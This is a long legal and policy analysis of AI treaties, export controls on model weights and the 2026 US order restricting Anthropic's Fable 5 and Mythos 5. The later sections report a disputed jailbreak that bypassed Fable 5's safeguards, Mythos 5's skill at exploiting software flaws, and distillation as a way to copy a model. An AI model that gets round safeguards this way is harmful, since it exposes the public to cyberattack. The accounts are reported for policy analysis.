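The main obstacle is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of private steel mills to prevent a strike that he said would endanger national defence. The Supreme Court held that he could not do so without authority from Congress. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson argued that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when Congress opposes it. An order to halt private training runs resembles Truman's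 seizure because it would also control private production in the name of national security.

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) offers the president some support. To free American hostages in Iran, President Carter had agreed to end American companies' lawsuits against Iran in US courts and send their claims to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement. A statute authorised part of it, and the court found that Congress had long accepted the settlement of claims by executive agreement. Presidents have no comparable history of using such agreements to limit what private companies may research or build. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the court also suggested that the reasoning in *Dames & Moore* might apply only where Congress has accepted a particularly long-standing practice.

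In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The Court found that the law interfered with the president's policy of settling Holocaust-era insurance claims through agreements with Germany and other countries. A president might similarly argue that an agreement with China displaced a state's AI law. If that argument succeeded, it would remove a restriction on developers but would not give the president power to impose a new one.

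Lower courts have been sceptical of sole executive agreements that conflict with federal statutes. In *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1953), the government sued an importer over Canadian potatoes, relying on an agreement the executive branch had made with Canada. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the agreement because the regulation of foreign commerce belongs to Congress, which had set a different procedure. The Supreme Court later affirmed the result on other grounds.

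A sole executive agreement is therefore unlikely to give the president enough power to restrict private developers. Mulligan recounts that some scholars accept a broader kind of executive agreement, which a president can conclude without specific authority if domestic law already allows the government to carry it out and Congress has not objected. The Obama administration used similar reasoning to join the Paris climate agreement. Critics respond that every agreement needs a basis in the Constitution, a ratified treaty or an act of Congress. Even under the broader view, the power to restrict a developer would have to come from an existing statute.

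International law might still require the United States to honor its agreement with China. The Vienna Convention's exception for consent that broke domestic law applies only if the violation was objectively evident to any state acting normally and in good faith. American courts have never drawn a clear line between agreements that need the Senate's consent and those that do not, so China could reasonably say that it saw no obvious violation. The president's letter could then bind the United States internationally while American companies remained free to train models.

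### Ratification in the United Kingdom, the European Union and China

In the United Kingdom, the government ratifies treaties, and Parliament has a limited power to stop it. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must normally put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the House of Commons votes against ratification in that time, the government can explain why it still wants to ratify, which starts another 21-day period. The Commons can block the treaty indefinitely by voting against it in each new period. If only the House of Lords votes against ratification, the government can go ahead after explaining why. A British government with a loyal majority in the Commons could therefore ratify an AI treaty quickly, whereas an American president whose party controls the Senate would usually still need votes from the other party.

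The European Union follows Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Council of the European Union authorises negotiations and later concludes the agreement, usually by a qualified majority of at least 55 percent of member states representing at least 65 percent of the Union's population. The European Parliament must also consent if the agreement covers a field in which it legislates jointly with the Council, as it did for the AI Act. Any member state, the Council, the Commission or the Parliament can ask the Court of Justice whether the agreement is compatible with the EU's founding treaties. If the court finds it incompatible, the Union cannot join without a change to the agreement or the founding treaties. An agreement that also covered military AI would probably need ratification by each member state, because defence remains largely a national responsibility.

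In China, the State Council, which is the central government, negotiates treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, including agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law. The State Council can approve many lesser agreements itself. The Standing Committee has about 170 members and usually meets every two months. The Communist Party controls the legislature, so a public defeat like the US Senate's 1999 rejection of the test ban treaty is very unlikely. The leadership can still leave a treaty unratified for decades, as it has with the test ban treaty.

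### Reservations and exit

A state can sometimes ratify a treaty without accepting all of it by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the legal effect of particular provisions for that state. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention allows reservations unless the treaty prohibits them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. A state might ratify clause A but reserve the right to let universities train without a licence. Any party that accepted this reservation could rely on the same exception in its dealings with that state. A reservation exempting all of the state's companies would almost certainly be incompatible with the treaty's purpose.

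The US Senate often makes its approval conditional on reservations, and the president cannot ratify a treaty without accepting them. In a treaty between two countries, a reservation is in effect a counter-offer. When the Senate approved the Jay Treaty with Britain in 1795, it insisted on suspending an article about trade with the British West Indies, and Britain agreed. If the Senate attached a reservation to an AI treaty with China, China could refuse it, and the treaty would fail.

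A state may leave a treaty under the treaty's terms or with the consent of all parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires at least twelve months' notice. Many arms treaties let a party leave on shorter notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used a similar clause to announce its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many parties do not recognise that withdrawal.

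The US Constitution does not specify who can end a treaty. In 1979, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Carter's termination of a defence treaty with Taiwan without deciding whether he had the power. In 2018, the Justice Department concluded in relation to NAFTA that a president could withdraw from a congressional-executive agreement without Congress's approval unless the authorising statute prevented it. In 2020, it went further and argued that withdrawing from a treaty is an exclusive presidential power that Congress cannot restrict. An AI agreement might therefore bind the United States only as long as successive presidents supported it. But withdrawal would not repeal a licensing statute that Congress had passed to carry out clause A, and developers would normally have to obey the statute until Congress changed it.

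Researchers have only recently begun to study how an AI agreement should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training compute agreed by China and the members of NATO, and proposes an initial term of five years. During that term, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the cap. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

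Under the same proposal, a party could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The main concern is that a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up with its members. Finke chose four months because that was roughly the fastest anyone had built a frontier data centre. The period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements. Such short notice would let members respond to an outside rival, but would also help a member that wanted to leave and race ahead. Finke acknowledges that the fixed term has a similar weakness, because developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its final years preparing for larger training runs.

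### The sceptic's first premise

The sceptic's first premise is that states will not ratify a treaty restricting powerful AI models. This is probably true of the United States under the Trump administration. The president wants to preserve the American lead, and only a small minority of senators have publicly asked him for an agreement with China.

Such forecasts can fail over longer periods. The UN adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948, and the United States ratified it forty years later. Unlike a bill, a treaty stays before the Senate from one Congress to the next, as the fact-checking site PolitiFact noted after the disability vote. A later Senate can therefore approve a treaty that an earlier one rejected, without new negotiation. One country's refusal to ratify also does not prevent others from ratifying. The European Union ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2026, while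 the United States had only signed it.

American refusal to ratify an AI treaty would severely weaken it, because many of the leading developers would be outside it. But a state's refusal does not limit what the treaty could require of states that do ratify. Clause A, for example, covers private training and possession inside a country whether or not the Senate approves it.

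## What arms and technology transfer regimes cover

The sceptic's second premise is that the international regimes for dangerous goods and technology cover only movement across borders. This is largely true of the Arms Trade Treaty and the four main export-control arrangements. In these texts, a "transfer" generally means moving an item, software or technical knowledge from one country to another, so a shop's sale of a rifle to a local customer would not normally count.

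### The text of the Arms Trade Treaty

The United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) covers eight categories of conventional weapons, from battle tanks and warships to small arms. Article 2 uses "transfer" to mean five activities of international trade: export, import, transit (passage through a third country), trans-shipment (a change of ship or vehicle on the way) and brokering (arranging a deal between others).

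Each party must run a national system to control these transfers. Before a government authorises an export, it must assess whether the weapons could be used for serious violations of human-rights or humanitarian law, among other dangers. It must refuse if the risk is "overriding".

The preamble to the Arms Trade Treaty reaffirms the right of every state to "regulate and control conventional arms exclusively within its territory" under its own legal or constitutional system. A preamble creates no obligations, but governments and courts use it to interpret a treaty's articles. This preamble supports the natural reading of Article 2, that the treaty leaves domestic sales and ownership to each state. It also leaves states free to adopt stricter rules at home.

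### The dispute over American gun owners

Many Americans nevertheless feared that the treaty would restrict private gun ownership. The Obama administration tried to rule out such restrictions during the negotiations. The Arms Control Association (2012) reported that the administration had secured a consensus rule, which let it block any text that crossed its "red lines". A supporter of the treaty quoted in the same report called the gun issue a red herring, because the negotiating framework excluded restrictions on domestic gun sales and ownership.

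In *UN holds final conference on arms trade treaty* (2013), the National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest American gun-rights group, said it would oppose any treaty that did not exclude civilian arms. The final text covers small arms without such an exception. The group's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, objected to Article 5, which requires a "national control list", and Article 10, which requires governments to regulate brokering. It argued that these provisions could lead to firearm registration and burden the millions of Americans who occasionally sell guns from their own collections. Opponents also worried about Article 12, which encourages importing states to keep records that include "end users, as appropriate".

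The treaty's wording gives these objections little support. A control list names types of weapon, not their owners. The treaty covers brokering only as part of international trade, so it does not apply to a sale between two neighbours in Ohio. Article 12 comes closest to requiring registration, but it obliges states to keep records only of exports and encourages them to record imports.

The American Bar Association's Center for Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in a February 2013 white paper on the draft treaty. According to ABA Journal's *U.S. opponents to Arms Trade Treaty aren’t swayed by an ABA center's*, the center found that the treaty "would not require new domestic regulations of firearms". The center argued that the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms does not cover most of the weapons in the treaty and gives nobody a right to arm foreigners abroad. It also argued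 that American import and export laws already met the treaty's standards.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made a narrower objection in The Daily Signal. Its analysts accepted the white paper's points about exports and about weapons such as combat aircraft, but said imports were the more important issue. In a later Daily Signal article, they added that the treaty requires states to prevent the diversion of imported weapons inside their own territory. Article 11 does require every state involved in a transfer to take measures against diversion, which can happen long after a weapon has crossed the border. But this duty covers only weapons traded internationally, and each government chooses its own measures.

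The UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty on 2 April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. Secretary of State John Kerry welcomed it, saying in a statement quoted by Snopes that nothing in it could infringe Americans' rights under domestic law or the Constitution. Kerry signed it that September, though more than fifty senators had already signalled their opposition, more than enough to block ratification. President Obama sent it to the Senate in December 2016, which never voted on it. President Trump announced at the NRA's annual meeting in April 2019 that he would withdraw the American signature, and in July his government told the UN that the United States did not intend to become a party.

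The treaty therefore imposes no rules on American gun owners. The United States is not a party, and even if the Senate had approved the treaty, it would not have required gun licences, because it governs international trade. The United Kingdom ratified the treaty in 2014, but its ban on most handguns comes from Acts of Parliament passed in 1997.

Sceptics who cite the Arms Trade Treaty as evidence about AI should distinguish its limited scope from American non-ratification. Non-ratification shows how hard it is to get a treaty through the Senate, but it isn't evidence of what a treaty can cover. Negotiators chose the limited scope, partly to satisfy the United States. They would hardly have needed to reassure governments about domestic arms if treaties could never cover them.

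### Four arrangements for dangerous technology

Four other arrangements coordinate controls on exports of weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

| Arrangement | Started | Main items on its lists | Russia a member? | China a member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Mid-1970s | Nuclear material, equipment and technology | Yes | Yes |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemicals, pathogens and equipment usable for chemical or biological weapons | No | No |
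| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones and their components | Yes | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and other dual-use technology | Yes | No |

None of the four regimes is a treaty. Members agree on lists of items and make a political commitment to control them, but each government decides for itself whether to grant each export licence. The lists become legally binding when governments copy them into domestic law, much as they did with the Basel standards for banks.

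The European Union, for example, puts the items from all four arrangements into a single annex to its dual-use regulation. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) uses codes in the margin to mark entries that come from particular international lists. Norway belongs to the same arrangements and copies the EU list, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026). A company that exports a listed item without a licence breaks its own country's law, even though the list began as a political commitment.

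The arrangements work by consensus, so any member can block a new entry. The European Commission (2025) attributed recent difficulties in reaching agreement to Russia's behaviour since its invasion of Ukraine. EU governments avoided the problem by making further commitments outside the consensus decisions. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains that the EU used these commitments to add its own entries in 2025 and 2026, including controls on quantum computers and advanced chips. A group of willing states could control exports of model weights in the same way, without a treaty or Russia's agreement.

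### Software and technology in the public domain

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) controls software and technology as well as physical goods. Its General Technology Note covers technology "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item. Exporting a drawing of a controlled engine part can therefore require a licence even if the part never leaves the factory.

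The lists do not control software or technology "in the public domain", meaning that someone has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright alone does not count as a restriction. The lists also exempt basic scientific research and most software sold to the general public that customers can install without much help. These exemptions protect journals, textbooks and open-source software, whose authors could not realistically get a licence for every foreign reader.

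The edition quoted here is from 2022, but the exclusion is still standard. The European Union's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists no changes to the general notes, which contain the exclusion. The *EU list of dual use items* (2025) applies a similar exclusion to nuclear technology.

For AI, the exclusion means that publishing a model's weights can remove them from control. A developer would put its weights in the public domain by letting anyone copy and share them, even if it kept the copyright, but not by giving them to selected customers who were forbidden to pass them on.

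### Whether the lists cover AI models

The Wassenaar lists do not mention the weights of a general-purpose AI model. The closest wording is in an entry on "neural computers", which refers to adjusting the weights of connections between components. But that entry covers devices whose hardware makes these adjustments, so it does not cover a file of model weights.

A model designed for hacking could come under Wassenaar's entries on intrusion software, meaning software that evades a computer's defences to take data or run outside instructions. The entries cover software "specially designed or modified" to generate, direct or deliver such programs. A general-purpose model that can write an exploit was not specially designed for that. A version that a company had trained further just to generate and deliver intrusion software would be much more likely to be covered.

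Recent updates to these regimes have not added controls on AI models. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions changes to controls on lasers, cameras and parachutes, but none on AI models. The Australia Group has discussed AI's benefits and risks but has not announced a control on models. National Law Review's account of the EU list that took effect in November 2026 describes new entries on data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment, but none on model weights. The shared lists also have no separate item for access to a model over a network.

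Governments can still control an unlisted item because of its intended use. Under EU law, an unlisted export needs a licence if a national authority tells the exporter that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Governments can also add national controls, as the United States did in June 2026 when it ordered one developer to get licences for two of its models.

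### China's proposed controls

China proposed a national rule in October 2026 that closely resembles clause C. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the rule would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or ranks in the global top ten on measures such as performance or use. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports a further condition, that the developer trained the model on "important data", which Chinese regulators define broadly by its relevance to national security and public safety.

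The choice of test makes a large difference. ChinaTalk found that, as of 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Clause C would therefore have covered none of the Chinese models released by then, although four had at least two trillion parameters.

The licensing rules are still a draft, but a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) noted in late November that the range of technologies and activities that companies must register remained unsettled.

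### Clause C in four cases

The effect of clause C depends on how a model's weights move, if they move at all.

Clause C covers emailing model weights abroad. A model with two trillion parameters takes up roughly a terabyte or more, so a developer would upload the file instead, but the method makes no legal difference. EU law already counts electronic transmission to a destination outside the Union as an export.

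A transfer to the developer's own foreign subsidiary should also be covered. China's draft likewise treats deploying a covered model overseas as an export, although a Chinese provider that owns the foreign servers could qualify for an automatic licence. In clause C, "to another state" might mean only to a foreign government, so "to any person in another state" would be better wording.

Clause C probably covers the first open publication of a model's weights, because a developer that puts weights on a public website makes them available to people in every country. EU law supports this reading because it defines export to include making software or technology available electronically to people outside the Union.

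If the parties added Wassenaar's public-domain exclusion, however, the clause would no longer cover published weights. A developer might even argue that publication itself was exempt, which would leave the parties controlling a private transfer to one foreign laboratory but not a release to all of them. The parties could prevent this by requiring authorisation before the first publication and exempting only later copies.

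China's draft rule does not cover technology that is already public, and the government has promised simplified licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

**A foreign user prompting a model hosted at home.** Clause C does not cover this case, because only prompts and replies cross the border. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) calls this "access to capability rather than possession of technology". A reply could contain controlled technology, such as instructions for making a listed missile part, but existing controls would then apply to the reply, not the model.

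This gap is large because a foreign customer looking for weaknesses in computer networks may need only the model's answers. The American order of June 2026 did treat access as an export, but Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that interpretation novel. Treaty parties could settle the issue by naming access in clause C.

Clause C does not apply to a sale between two companies in one country, such as a California developer selling model weights to a Texas company, however poorly the buyer protects the weights. It would apply if the buyer later sent them abroad.

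The buyer's nationality can matter under national law. American rules treat the release of some technology to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export". China's temporary registration duty applies when control of a listed technology passes to a foreign entity. ChinaTalk connects this duty to Meta's 2025 agreement to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed. Clause C does not extend its coverage in this way.

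### How a transfer rule affects companies at home

Clause C does not restrict domestic training, possession or use, but a government would probably have to impose some duties on companies inside its territory to enforce it.

The most important domestic rules concern security. A government whose only duty is to refuse licences need not act when a laboratory leaves its weights on a poorly protected server. If clause C instead required each party to prevent unauthorised transfers, as Article 11 of the Arms Trade Treaty does for diversion, governments would have good reason to set rules on who can copy weights and how companies detect theft. *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) lists mandatory information security among the possible subjects of a binding AI agreement. Security Council Resolution 1540 already requires states to secure materials related to weapons of mass destruction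 at home.

The Arms Trade Treaty also requires governments to keep export records for at least ten years, and EU law requires companies to keep theirs for at least five. With a similar rule for model weights, regulators could see which companies held copies and where they had sent them. The records would be incomplete, because a company that never exported anything would have nothing to report.

End-use duties require an exporter to find out who will receive an item and what they will do with it. China collects both pieces of information on its temporary registration form. A developer licensing its weights to a foreign hospital might have to show that the hospital could protect them and would not pass them on. Many developers would probably use the same checks for domestic customers, because one system is simpler to run than two, but clause C would not require them to.

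Transfer rules can have a much stronger effect on developers in the importing country. A company that cannot buy advanced chips may be unable to train a large model, even if its government has joined no treaty and imposes no limit. Baker argues that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because few companies make them and governments can count them, track them and deny them to particular buyers. The EU's controls cover chips that score at least 6,000 on a measure of peak computing power, including Nvidia's H100, which scores nearly 16,000. Such controls give exporting states some power over private training abroad, but none over a developer that already has enough chips.

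The domestic duties also have limits. A developer with no foreign customers would not need to apply for an export licence or check end users. It might still have to secure its weights, because a thief could take them abroad.

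## US export controls and the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States regulates exports of dual-use goods, software and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. On 12 June 2026, the department used those regulations to bar foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two newest AI models from the American developer Anthropic. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the order eighteen days later, before any court had ruled on it.

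### What counts as an export

The regulations cover goods, software and technology, which they call "items". They apply to nearly every item in the United States and to American items abroad, whether or not the item is on a control list. Most unlisted items can go to most countries without a licence, but BIS can require one because of who will use the item or how. A licence requirement can apply to four kinds of transaction.

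| Term | Meaning | Example with model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States | An American developer uploads its weights to a customer's server in Japan |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | The developer gives a copy to a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office |
| Re-export | Sending an item from one foreign country to another | The Japanese customer sends the weights to Brazil |
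| In-country transfer | Changing the user or the use of an item within one foreign country | The Japanese customer sells the weights to another company in Japan |

The term "in-country transfer" covers only transfers within a foreign country, so none of the four terms covers a sale of weights between two American companies inside the United States.

The deemed-export rule depends on nationality. A foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, with a few exceptions such as refugees. Companies organised abroad also count. A release occurs when inspecting an item reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or when the person receives either in speech or writing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the law treats such a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

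The regulations exclude published information and software, much as the Wassenaar lists exclude the public domain, so they usually do not cover openly published weights.

BIS normally changes its controls by publishing a rule. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on particular transactions immediately and without public comment. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

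### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The control on weights, entry 4E091 on the US export control list, covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in clauses A, B and C.

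Entry 4E091 worked much like clause C, though with some exceptions, and left training and possession at home unrestricted.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS formally removed entry 4E091 only when a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The entry was therefore unenforced but still in the regulations when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. Commerce did not rely on it, and it would have been a poor basis for an order about customers, because they never receive the weights.

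### The order from launch to withdrawal

Anthropic launched both models on 9 June 2026, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Fable 5 was the version for the general public. Its safeguards passed certain questions, including some about cybersecurity and biology, to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer such restrictions and was particularly good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

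At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown (Mondaq, 2026), the letter required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models. This covered providing them to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

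The order did not prohibit Americans from using either model, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Wilful violations of the Export Control Reform Act can bring prison sentences of up to twenty years, so it was risky to keep serving users of unknown nationality.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the exemption covered deemed exports, so an approved organisation could let its foreign employees use the model. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of approved American institutions at more than 100. Anthropic's foreign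 employees could also use Mythos 5 again, but the letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on procedures for future releases, and report any "malicious activity". An order based on export law produced commitments about how a private company monitors and releases its models at home. Neither side said whether those commitments were legally enforceable.

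### Two accounts of the reasons

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, was more specific, saying that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. News organisations identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. He compared what the jailbreak made possible to an operational cyber weapon.

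Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. According to the company, officials had given only verbal evidence of a jailbreak that consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

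Both sides accepted that someone had bypassed at least some of Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagreed about how much this added to what an attacker could already do. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, reports that one security researcher who saw the work considered it ordinary defensive research. He also mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but it came from a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it. There is not enough public evidence to establish which account is right.

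### Whether a model is a controlled item

To defend the order, the government would first have had to show that the models were items under the regulations. It would have had little trouble showing this for the weights, which Rozenshtein calls the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the actual technology.

Lutnick's letter, however, imposed a licence requirement on the models, not specifically on their weights. According to Mondaq, this may be the first time Commerce has treated a model itself as controlled technology. The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. The regulations use "required" instead of "necessary", which sounds narrower. Commerce did not identify the item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary to develop, produce or use.

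Commerce could have answered that a model able to write working attack code is technology for developing intrusion software, which the United States already controls. But people write such software without Mythos 5, so it is hard to call the model "necessary" or "required" to develop it. The government could more easily have argued that "model" in the letter meant the weights and the software that runs them. Under that reading, the models would have been items the government could control, but it would have been harder to explain how an ordinary customer received one.

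Anthropic had a possible defence under the exclusion for published material, since anyone could subscribe to Fable 5. Harvard Law Review calls this defence plausible, but it seems weak for the weights, which Anthropic had kept secret, and weaker for Mythos 5, which was never open to the general public.

### Whether access is a release

The government would next have had to show that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Commerce relied on two kinds of export: sending or taking the model out of the United States, and releasing it to a foreign person.

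A customer in Canada who prompts a model on a server in Virginia receives only a reply, so it is hard to say anyone has sent the model to Canada. For a Canadian in California, nothing needs to cross the border, so Commerce had to show a release to that person. But customers see only the model's answers, not its weights, design or source code.

BIS's past statements favour Anthropic's customers. When it revised its definitions in 2016, the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily one. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that customers who use software remotely, without receiving technology or source code, do not receive an export. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions since, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

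The treatment of ordinary software also supports the customers' position. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code.

Commerce's best reply would be that access gives users the means to extract the technology through distillation. A rival can send a model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which transfers some of the original's abilities without its weights. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds that object code can also be laboriously reverse-engineered, yet the regulations do not treat giving it to a foreigner in the United States as a release. The comparison is imperfect because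 a distilled model may be valuable even if it reproduces only part of the original. But the distillation argument supports, at most, restrictions on users who send that many questions, which few customers do.

Rozenshtein also considers a theory in which the controlled technology is some of the model's answers rather than the model itself. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user information necessary to develop a controlled hacking tool, Anthropic would clearly have released that information. This theory fits the regulations better, but it would not easily support an order against all foreign use, because most answers contain no controlled technology. The government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too unreliable to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute. Lutnick's letter also did not mention particular answers or specify which controlled items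 they might help someone make.

Congress was considering the same gap before the order. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology, but the Senate has not passed it. Critics of the order infer from the bill that BIS did not already have this power. The bill is some evidence for that view, particularly because BIS had supported it, but Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

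Under the existing rules, the stronger argument is that ordinary customers' access is not a release. The order had a better basis for covering foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, since showing them the weights is probably a deemed export. Rozenshtein points out that cutting off those employees could have removed some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

### The two provisions that Commerce cited

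Lutnick based the order on Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act and Section 744.22 of the regulations. Both would have needed a broad reading to support it.

Section 4817(b)(1) directs Commerce to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, including by telling a person that they need a licence, which supports imposing them by letter. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. On 18 June, members of Congress asked Commerce to name every authority it relied on and asked about the interagency requirements, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

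The provision also covers only exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The act's definition of an export includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Because the definition begins with "includes", Commerce could argue that other acts also count. It would still have to explain why using a model resembles the listed acts, given its earlier advice that using software remotely does not.

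Section 744.22 lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela. Mondaq accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the order applied to every foreign person, including civilians in countries such as Denmark and Canada. Mondaq describes a worldwide requirement on these grounds as "without precedent".

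The government could defend the order's breadth by arguing that an order limited to a few countries might have been easy to evade. A Chinese intelligence officer could use an account registered in a third country, and Anthropic could not reliably identify its users. But BIS could make the same argument about almost any online service, and Section 744.22 would then no longer be a rule about particular countries and users.

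A neighbouring rule, Section 744.6, might have suited a narrower order. It requires Americans to obtain a licence before they provide support, including services, to military-intelligence users in the same countries. Under that rule, Commerce could have restricted access for Chinese military intelligence without first proving an export, but Commerce would have had much more difficulty using it to justify a ban on every foreigner.

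### How dangerous a model must be

The legal dispute leaves open whether such controls are a good idea. Hoefer distinguishes two standards for them. A government could restrict only models that let an adversary do something other available systems do not, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, whether or not other systems have it.

Anthropic's defence relied on the narrower standard. If public models could already find the same flaws, blocking Fable 5 would harm American companies and their allies without denying attackers much. Hoefer also takes the broader standard seriously, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. Waiting for proof that a model adds something new may mean acting too late. The broader standard is easier for officials to apply, because they don't need to know what every other model can do, but nearly every leading model would meet it.

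A government centre already tested models before release under agreements with the large developers, but the United States had no published rule for which test results would lead to a restriction. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in a statute. This objection is about procedure, so it would apply even if Sacks was right about the danger.

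### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only reported lawsuit against the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Legion used Fable 5 to build and run its products, and it sued the government in Washington, D.C., on 23 June. The order had immediately cut off its software developers in Canada, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, and Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to set the order aside and planned to request a preliminary order blocking its enforcement.

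Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). As part of the second claim, Legion argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, which the emergency powers act protects partly for free-speech reasons.

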